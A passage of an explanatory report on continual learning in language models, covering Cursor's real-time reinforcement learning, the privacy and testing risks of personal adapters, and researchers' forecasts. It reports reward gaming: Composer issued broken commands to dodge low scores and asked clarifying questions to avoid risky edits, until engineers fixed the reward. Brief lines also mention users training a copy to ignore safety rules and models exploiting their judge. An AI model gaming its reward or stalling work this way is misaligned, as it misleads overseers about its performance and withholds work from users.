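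The training formula applies only to suggestions made by the current weights, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect users' reactions to it. In September 2025 this cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a rate 28 per cent higher. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions barely changed and that the model mostly learned when not to make a suggestion. If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of every 79.

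Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle that collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. Each cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. When Cursor compared groups of users, the model's edits stayed in their code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent, and latency fell by 10.3 per cent. The gains are modest, and Cursor reported them for its own product without margins of error.

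None of the proposals in the last section's table had shown learning from ordinary feedback. Cursor's models do, although its engineers had to design the reward, and what they learn persists for all users. The feedback is noisy, and Jackson and colleagues need large batches to make progress. One user's remark has almost no effect among billions of tokens, and when two users want opposite things, a single set of weights can satisfy both only if the context distinguishes them. The shared model would learn what programmers generally accept, but Patel wants an editor who knows his channel. Jackson and colleagues are looking into versions for particular organisations or kinds of work.

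### Testing, privacy and undoing updates

Cursor tests each new version of Composer for significant drops in performance before release, which is practical for a few versions a day. With personal adapters, a million users would produce a million new models every night. If testing each one took ten minutes of processor time, the company would need about 7,000 processors running constantly, 20 times as many as the training itself. It could test only a sample, or limit how far training may move each adapter from the original model, but neither would establish that a particular user's model still refuses dangerous requests.

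At Davos in January 2026, Yejin Choi warned that earlier safety tests may no longer hold. Her warning rests on a rule students learn early, which is to keep training and testing separate. Transformer reports that she called mixing them "almost a sin". Developers separate them so that test scores show how a model will behave on new material, and a model that keeps training after its safety tests breaks that separation.

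If each user had personal weights, someone who deliberately taught the model bad behaviour would damage only their own copy. But they might train that copy to ignore its safety rules, and the change would last, whereas a manipulative prompt works only while it is in the context. With shared weights, the bad behaviour would reach everyone, although large training batches make it harder for any one person to teach it.

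A model can learn bad habits even from well-meaning users. Jackson and colleagues originally left invalid commands out of Composer's training data, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a low score. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since the reward didn't penalise code it hadn't written, and the rate of editing fell sharply. Cursor's engineers spotted the second problem through monitoring and corrected the reward in both cases. They argue that such tricks are easier to notice with real users than with simulated tasks. That is true when the user wants working code and soon finds out whether it works, but someone who asks for advice or company may approve of an answer that harms them.

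Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, warns that a fast, personalised feedback loop to a company's AI system could have dystopian results. Transformer, which quotes him, points out that social media algorithms already adapt to each user. Lambert would welcome continual learning if companies had better incentives, but as things stand, he would rather they not offer it to the public.

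Shared updates also create a privacy risk, because language models can reproduce passages from their training data. If a company trains one model on all its customers' sessions, a password or an unreleased product name from one customer's code could turn up in another's suggestions. Removing confidential material before training helps, but software cannot always identify it. Personal adapters keep each user's material in a separate file, so the main danger is loading the wrong file. The company can also delete a user's data simply by erasing the adapter and the records it was trained on. Removing one person's influence from shared weights would mean returning to an earlier version and repeating the later training without that person's data.

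Every method needs a way to undo a bad update. Mind Lab's system saves each trained adapter as a fixed version, so a server can return to an earlier one without changing the shared model. Keeping 30 nightly versions of a 34-megabyte adapter takes about a gigabyte per user, or a petabyte for a million users.

Restoring an earlier version also removes everything the model has learned since. If the model picks up a wrong rule on the 3rd of the month and the user notices on the 20th, restoring the version from the 2nd erases more than two weeks of good lessons along with the bad one. The company could train on those lessons again if it had kept the data. If the lessons were in a file of notes instead, the user could delete just the line that contains the rule.

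## Did researchers find the proposals convincing as answers to the timeline objection?

Few well-known researchers evaluated the 2025 papers specifically, and those who did mostly saw progress but not an answer to Patel's timeline objection. Many more people made forecasts about continual learning in general, and some, including the head of Anthropic, expected a solution within a year or two. But the reasons they gave don't rest on Titans, Hope, SEAL or sparse memory updates, so their optimism doesn't show that they found those methods convincing.

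### Verdicts on the papers

*Nested Learning* drew the most comment. According to Transformer, it attracted the attention of many researchers at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in late 2025. When an investor asked Ali Behrouz how far his results went towards continual learning, he said the question was really hard and that what he had presented might be enough, "but I doubt that". Google had been less cautious in its announcement, which raised the possibility of avoiding catastrophic forgetting completely.

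Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea was "already around" and that the work was not a breakthrough. He thought it probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". The paper's best evidence, the experiment with Manchu and Kalamang, is consistent with a small reduction in forgetting.

Liu also objected that all the current approaches rely on people to feed the model neatly packaged data. The objection applies less to test-time training, which learns from whatever text arrives, than to the experiments that tested lasting skills, most of which used expert answers or problems that a program could mark. Liu said human-level learning would require a system to collect its own training data from arbitrary experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and take in new information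 without overwriting the old. Patel's editor does all of this when a video performs badly and nobody tells him why.

Liu also worried about control. When several learning systems run in parallel inside one model, he said, "you don't really know who's making the mistakes". Hope is open to this criticism because four of its memories set the learning rule for a fifth, and all of them change as the model reads.

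Chris Paxton, a roboticist and AI researcher, objected that the experiments were too small. Hope had 760 million to 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion in Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and Paxton thought Hope was "far from use on anything more than toy tasks". The Llama 3 models that Behrouz and colleagues converted were larger, but the tests were still simple. Nobody has shown that the method fails in larger models, so Paxton's objection is that there is no evidence yet that it works in them.

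Researchers also disagree about what the problem covers. Shibhansh Dohare, who works on continual and reinforcement learning, told Transformer that popular commentators on AI think only of language models, while many academics think of all AI systems. A robot can face far more kinds of situations than a text-only model. A method could therefore satisfy Patel, who wants a better editor, without solving most of Dohare's problem.

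An essay posted on an online forum in early 2026 was more optimistic. The writer found Titans and Nested Learning especially promising and expected the leading companies' models to use their techniques fairly soon, partly because Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had mentioned Titans as something Google could build into a future Gemini. But the writer had found nobody who had trained Titans with a larger computing budget than the original paper's, and thought the method that finally worked might look quite different.

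The writer expected the first uses to avoid personal weights because they are expensive to serve. For example, a company might train a shared model on recent news so that the model knew about events without searching. Later, a business might pay for a version trained on its own code, documents and messages. Senior engineers can cost more than $200,000 a year, so a business could afford a lot of computing for a model that knew its work as well as they did.

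One reader replied that the main obstacle was data. The long texts used for training are books, PDFs and snippets joined together, and none of them shows someone failing, getting feedback and improving. The reader suggested that Titans might already be capable of crude continual learning, but nobody would know because nobody had trained it on examples of learning. Collecting such examples would be expensive, though large companies could probably afford it. Researchers could instead build a tendency to learn into the architecture, and the reader thought the end-to-end method of Tandon and colleagues came closest to this. They could also use reinforcement learning on tasks that reward improvement, but it is expensive, and models often find ways to cheat the reward.

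Another reader had assumed that the data would come from users' sessions, but the two were discussing different stages of training. A deployed model could learn from sessions once outer training had taught it how to learn. That outer training happens before release, and data for it are scarce.

### Forecasts about continual learning in general

The forecasts below are about whether and when AI systems will learn on the job, by any method.

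| Speaker | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster | June 2025 | Even odds by the end of 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | June 2025 | Even odds by 2032 |
| Andrej Karpathy, founding member of OpenAI | October 2025 | About a decade to fix this and other weaknesses of AI agents |
| Ilya Sutskever, head of Safe Superintelligence | November 2025 | Five to twenty years until AI learns like a person and becomes superhuman |
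| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic researcher | December 2025 | Probably solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | February 2026 | "A good chance" of a solution in the next year or two |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, blogger | February 2026 | Solved mainly with notes and context, and clearly so within the year |

The dates are not directly comparable. Patel and Kokotajlo were forecasting an AI that learns as easily as a human employee in any white-collar job. Douglas did not define "satisfying", and Mowshowitz would count even a model that never changes its weights. Amodei, Douglas and Sutskever also work for companies that would profit from a solution.

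### Amodei's case for an early solution

In the summer of 2025, Amodei said Anthropic had "some evidence" that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed, but he did not say publicly what the evidence was. When Douglas made his forecast later that year, some people online wondered whether Anthropic's researchers knew something others did not.

Amodei explained his view at more length on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. Patel asked when an AI would match a video editor who had spent six months learning his taste. Amodei answered that a sufficiently capable model would learn the same things by using a computer to look through Patel's earlier interviews, the reactions to them and his edit history, and by asking him and his staff questions, and would then do the job with that knowledge. He saw skill at operating a computer as one of the main obstacles, and said that scores on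 OSWorld, a test of this skill, had risen from about 15 per cent to between 65 and 70 per cent in 15 months.

Patel objected that better computer use would not help his own tools, which handled only text. He now rated a model's work picking clips from a transcript at perhaps seven out of ten, up from the five he had given such tasks in June, but he still had no way to help it improve as he would an employee.

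Amodei then said that users of Claude Code rarely complained that it lacked a year's experience at their company. Patel thought programming was a special case because the codebase acts as an external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei replied that this supported his argument, because if a model can read the code and then do what takes a new employee six months to learn, the knowledge was already available in text.

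They disagree about how much of a job someone has written down, or could write down. The experiments described earlier only partly support Amodei, because Tablan and colleagues' agent often failed even when it had access to the correct answer. But their agent used a weaker model than the later ones Amodei was making predictions about.

Amodei also argued that continual learning may not be necessary. He said that training gives a model far broader knowledge than any person has, and that its context window gives it something like a weaker, shorter form of learning on the job. He compared reading a million tokens to days or weeks of human reading. Together, he said, these "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center. He was not sure of this, but he expected them at least to earn AI companies trillions of dollars. In an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat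 that month, he suggested that preventing AI systems from learning continually might be one way to keep them safe.

When Patel pressed him for solutions, Amodei named one, longer context windows, which he called an engineering problem and not a research problem. In the 70-billion-weight model that Eyuboglu and colleagues considered, the keys and values for six months of an editor's reading would take up about 5.3 terabytes per user, more than 60 times the memory of a large graphics processor. Newer designs store less per token, but Amodei agreed that holding and moving all this data is the hard part. Patel also raised the drop in quality in very long contexts, which Amodei blamed on companies training models on shorter texts than the models later handle.

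Amodei guessed, at about even odds, that an AI editor as good as a human editor with six months' experience would arrive in one to three years. He put the chance of all this happening within ten years at 95 to 99 per cent. If he is right about longer contexts, Patel's timeline would be too slow, but the 2025 proposals would have contributed little to the faster progress.

### Lambert and Mowshowitz on present methods

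In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (2025), Nathan Lambert argued that the kind of learning Patel describes does not matter for the present course of AI. He considers existing systems AGI already. He expects that language models will never learn as people do, but that larger models, longer reasoning and better retrieval will make the difference impossible to see from outside. "The path to continual learning is more context and more horsepower," he wrote. He thinks researchers will eventually build systems that learn as people do, but that these will be a new type of AI rather than a better version of today's language models. He therefore doubts that the 2025 proposals are needed, but offers little evidence on whether they work.

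Mowshowitz argued in 2025 that Patel had not tried hard enough. If a model starts giving good suggestions after four paragraphs of correction, a user could collect several such exchanges and include them at the start of every session. If Claude Code undoes an optimisation because the reason disappeared from the summary, a comment in the code could preserve the reason. He pointed out that companies often lose money on new employees for years while training them, and that Patel's hundred hours of work on his tools were little by comparison.

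Patel offered bets on one ability arriving by 2028 and another by 2032, and Mowshowitz was inclined to expect both sooner. By February 2026 Mowshowitz was also arguing against training lessons into weights. Companies release better models every few months, so anyone who updates the weights must repeat the process with each release or stay one model behind. For example, personal adapters stop working when a company replaces the shared model.

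*Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026) similarly predicts that improvements in memory will make note-taking quite useful over 2026 and 2027. It reports that Kimi K2.5, an open model from China, treated a note at the start of its context as important even when it was irrelevant to the request, while Claude ignored an irrelevant note about apples. The paper expects models to get better at handling notes as companies train them for it.

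Mirtaheri and colleagues' agent gained more from stored attempts than from weight updates, which supports the case for notes. But every system in *Continual Learning Bench* missed most of the available improvement, so notes may well be the better method at present without yet being good enough for the job Patel describes.

### Karpathy and Sutskever on the research still needed

Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He was impressed by programming agents and used them daily, but he listed several weaknesses that he thought would take about that long to fix, including their lack of continual learning, limited intelligence and inability to use a computer properly. The Dwarkesh Podcast headed the interview "The problems are tractable, but they're still difficult." Models became much better at using computers in the following year, so part of his list dated quickly.

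Karpathy expected continual learning to require a major change to the algorithms behind language models. According to Transformer, he thought the field was "three or four or five" big papers away from a solution. Because the 2025 proposals offer new algorithms, he may view them more favourably than Lambert does. He didn't say whether he counted any of them among those papers.

Sutskever gave a different diagnosis in a November 2025 interview. He said the age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025, was giving way to another age of research. He also said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this fundamental. If people learn faster because they generalize more from each experience, then storing lessons in weights solves only part of the problem, because a model would retain each correction but still generalize too little from it.

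His company, Safe Superintelligence, is nevertheless interested in learning after release. The Dwarkesh Podcast labels one part of the interview as being about how the company's model "will learn from deployment". The company has published almost nothing about its methods, so his forecast of five to twenty years rests on his judgment rather than on results that others can check.

### Kokotajlo and Greenblatt on the size of the gap

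Kokotajlo, an author of the rapid AI progress scenario *AI 2027*, agreed with Patel that models in 2025 could not learn as people do. But in a comment under Patel's June essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he argued that algorithmic progress would accelerate once AI systems could program better than the best people, so innovations that might seem due in 2032 would arrive years earlier.

In the scenario, companies update their models with another round of fine-tuning every week, and later every day, increasingly using data from real work. This clumsy method appears in early 2027, and a more elegant one replaces it by the middle of the year. Cursor's frequent updates to Composer already resemble the clumsy method. Kokotajlo's argument depends on AI researchers replacing frequent fine-tuning with a better algorithm, and no company has shown that they can.

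Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, shared Patel's rough estimate of 2032 for things "going crazy" and agreed that learning on the job is very useful. He disagreed with Patel's dismissal of reinforcement learning as too unlike human learning. Greenblatt argued that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that a model could do the same, using a colleague's comments or its own judgment of the result as the reward.

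On this view, current models have two shortcomings, both of degree. They judge their own work less well, particularly when training pushes them to find flaws in the judge, and they learn less from each example. Greenblatt thought both were improving. The experiments support him on where the shortcomings are, but shortcomings of degree can still be very large. Ye and colleagues' model drew some false lessons from its own games, and Active Reading needed vast amounts of text to teach simple facts.

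Greenblatt gave rough figures for the size of the gap. He put the computation in a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ operations and expected companies to run training jobs of 10²⁷ soon, enough for about 3,300 lifetimes. If an AI could learn as much as a person from each experience with the same amount of computation, a company could almost immediately train a vastly superhuman one. He concluded that AI would have to learn less from each example or use much more computation on it. He expected AI to use tricks such as learning something once and copying it to every instance, and so to fully automate AI research before matching the best people at learning from few examples.

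Greenblatt also suggested that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning could probably already handle Patel's podcast tasks, and that an AI could run the training itself, but no company offered this as an easy product. He didn't test the suggestion. Cursor's results give it some support, though Cursor learns from all its users and Patel's one channel would provide less data.

### Patel's essay of December 2025

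Patel (2025) returned to his argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, a few weeks after Google published *Nested Learning*, but did not discuss any of the year's proposals. He wrote that AIs had no "robust efficient way" to pick up the skills particular to one company. In June he had said there was no obvious way to add continual learning. The newer wording allows for methods that exist but don't yet work well or efficiently.

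Patel's main new argument was that the way AI companies spend their money doesn't fit short timelines. The companies pay suppliers to build practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or make a financial model in Excel. Patel argued that this effort is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't.

Patel considered the reply that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. He accepted this for browsers and other standard tools, but not for the many small skills that depend on one workplace. At a dinner, a biologist told him that she had recently examined slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model to solve it. Patel argued that the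 next laboratory prepares its slides differently and that nobody will build a training pipeline for each such task, whereas a person learns the task from a few words of explanation.

The example explains what he wants, but the spending argument is less convincing about the companies. A company that expected to solve continual learning in two years would still want to sell a model that could use Excel in the meantime. So the practice environments show that the companies don't have continual learning today, but they are weak evidence about when the companies expect it.

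He was just as doubtful about Kokotajlo's route. He wrote that researchers have struggled for most of a century to find the algorithm for AGI, and he found it very implausible that an automated researcher would find it while lacking a child's basic learning ability. An anonymous commenter on the essay defended the scenario but now expected it to take longer. The commenter argued that the AI would only have to speed up ordinary research, so that 5 to 15 years of work took one to three.

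The same commenter suggested that a large group of AI agents might learn as an organisation even if no single agent could. The group could notice from its work with customers that it lacked some skill, build practice environments, train on them and update the shared model. It might need a thousand times as much data as a person, but tens of thousands of copies could collect it. The commenter said this would not work for skills that nobody can practise in bulk, such as winning a war. Learning one podcaster's taste poses the same problem on a smaller scale, because only that podcaster can give the feedback.

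Patel expected gradual progress. He compared continual learning to in-context learning, which OpenAI's GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and researchers have been improving since. He predicted that the laboratories would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning. He thought it would be real progress, but that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years, which is consistent with his June date of 2032. He expected that by 2030 the companies would have made significant progress on continual learning and be earning hundreds of billions of dollars, but would not have automated all knowledge work.

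### Douglas's forecast in October 2026

Douglas's forecast covers all of 2026, so in early October it still had almost three months left. If the test is an AI that learns the way Patel's editors do, the evidence so far is against the forecast. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel still treated continual learning as not yet working, and he repeated his saxophone comparison for models that write notes from one session to the next. His judgment carries some weight because he follows the companies closely, but he is not neutral about his own thesis.

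Other specialists also still described continual learning as an unsolved problem. In Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (May 2026), Andrew Lampinen wrote that the field had concentrated on what turned out to be the wrong problems, and that people were still better at continual learning than AI. In *Scaling up Continual Learning*, presented at an engineering conference, Malde (2026) described training models on their production use. On-policy self-distillation gave plenty of feedback, but long tasks with many tool calls exposed new difficulties, including hints leaking from the training set-up and trouble with deployment.

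New companies have formed to work on the problem. Engram, which Jessy Lin founded with Dan Biderman, wants its models to know a customer's business the way an employee of several years does. In 2026, the investment firm Sequoia Capital still called the idea of putting that knowledge into the weights contrarian. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed are more radical. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton said language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence and called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, a modified training algorithm. The two aim to build a mind with a trillion weights that keeps learning on 20 watts of power, a goal far beyond any published result.

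The products in use are closer to what Lambert and Mowshowitz described than to what the 2025 papers proposed. Even the best agent in *Continual Learning Exam* relied on notes and skills, with its weights frozen. Cursor does update weights from use, which is arguably closest to the early version that Patel predicted. But Cursor calls the method real-time reinforcement learning, and its measured gains were small.

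A laboratory could have a working method for some time before outsiders could test it. Amodei said in February that Anthropic was working on continual learning, and Patel notes that the company used its Mythos model internally for about four months before releasing it in June. This possible delay is a reason to keep the question open until the year ends, but not to count the forecast as met.

### Who changed their mind

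Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, said in February 2026 that two new programming systems, Codex 5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, had changed his thinking. When he gave Opus 4.6 a complex project, it looked through his earlier projects, found that a dataset had once needed an unusual preparation step, and planned for it. He compared this to what an engineer learns over weeks or months, and concluded that models could achieve much of the same without a breakthrough in continual learning. His example is evidence that models can use notes and files to carry lessons from one project to the next. But the example comes from software, where Patel had already accepted that most of what matters is text.

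Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes about AI, took a position between the two camps that month. He thought in-context learning was almost sufficient, and that anyone who wanted more would probably compress a session's keys and values into a small change to the weights, then check the updated model against the old one, a method close to context distillation. He doubted this would help much while companies kept releasing smarter models every few months, and he worried about the privacy of users whose data a model had absorbed.

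Patel still thought that models need to learn on the job, but he changed his mind about what would follow. In December 2025 he expected that the first company to make progress would not gain a runaway advantage, because rivals would copy its method and the millionth AI consultant would learn little that the first thousand had not. By August 2026 he expected the leader's advantage to grow, since a better model attracts more users, whose work then improves it further. He also expected customers to find it hard to switch to another company's model, because doing so would be like dismissing an employee who had spent months learning the business.

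He expected large organisations to benefit first. By his rough calculation, a server needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to run a model like DeepSeek V3 efficiently, and running a separate full copy for one user might be a hundred times less efficient, or worse. Low-rank adapters would avoid most of that inefficiency, as Patel acknowledged, so his prediction depends on whether adapters can hold enough of what a model learns.

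AI safety researchers also disagreed. In a small, informal survey published in 2026, five of the seven who answered thought it less than 50 per cent likely that AI agents capable of continual learning would be widespread within three years, and estimates differed by as much as 70 percentage points. But four of six thought the first AI able to do most paid work would more likely than not be such an agent. One respondent gave widespread use within three years a 40 per cent chance, but would have given 65 per cent to working prototypes held back from general release by cost, reliability or security.
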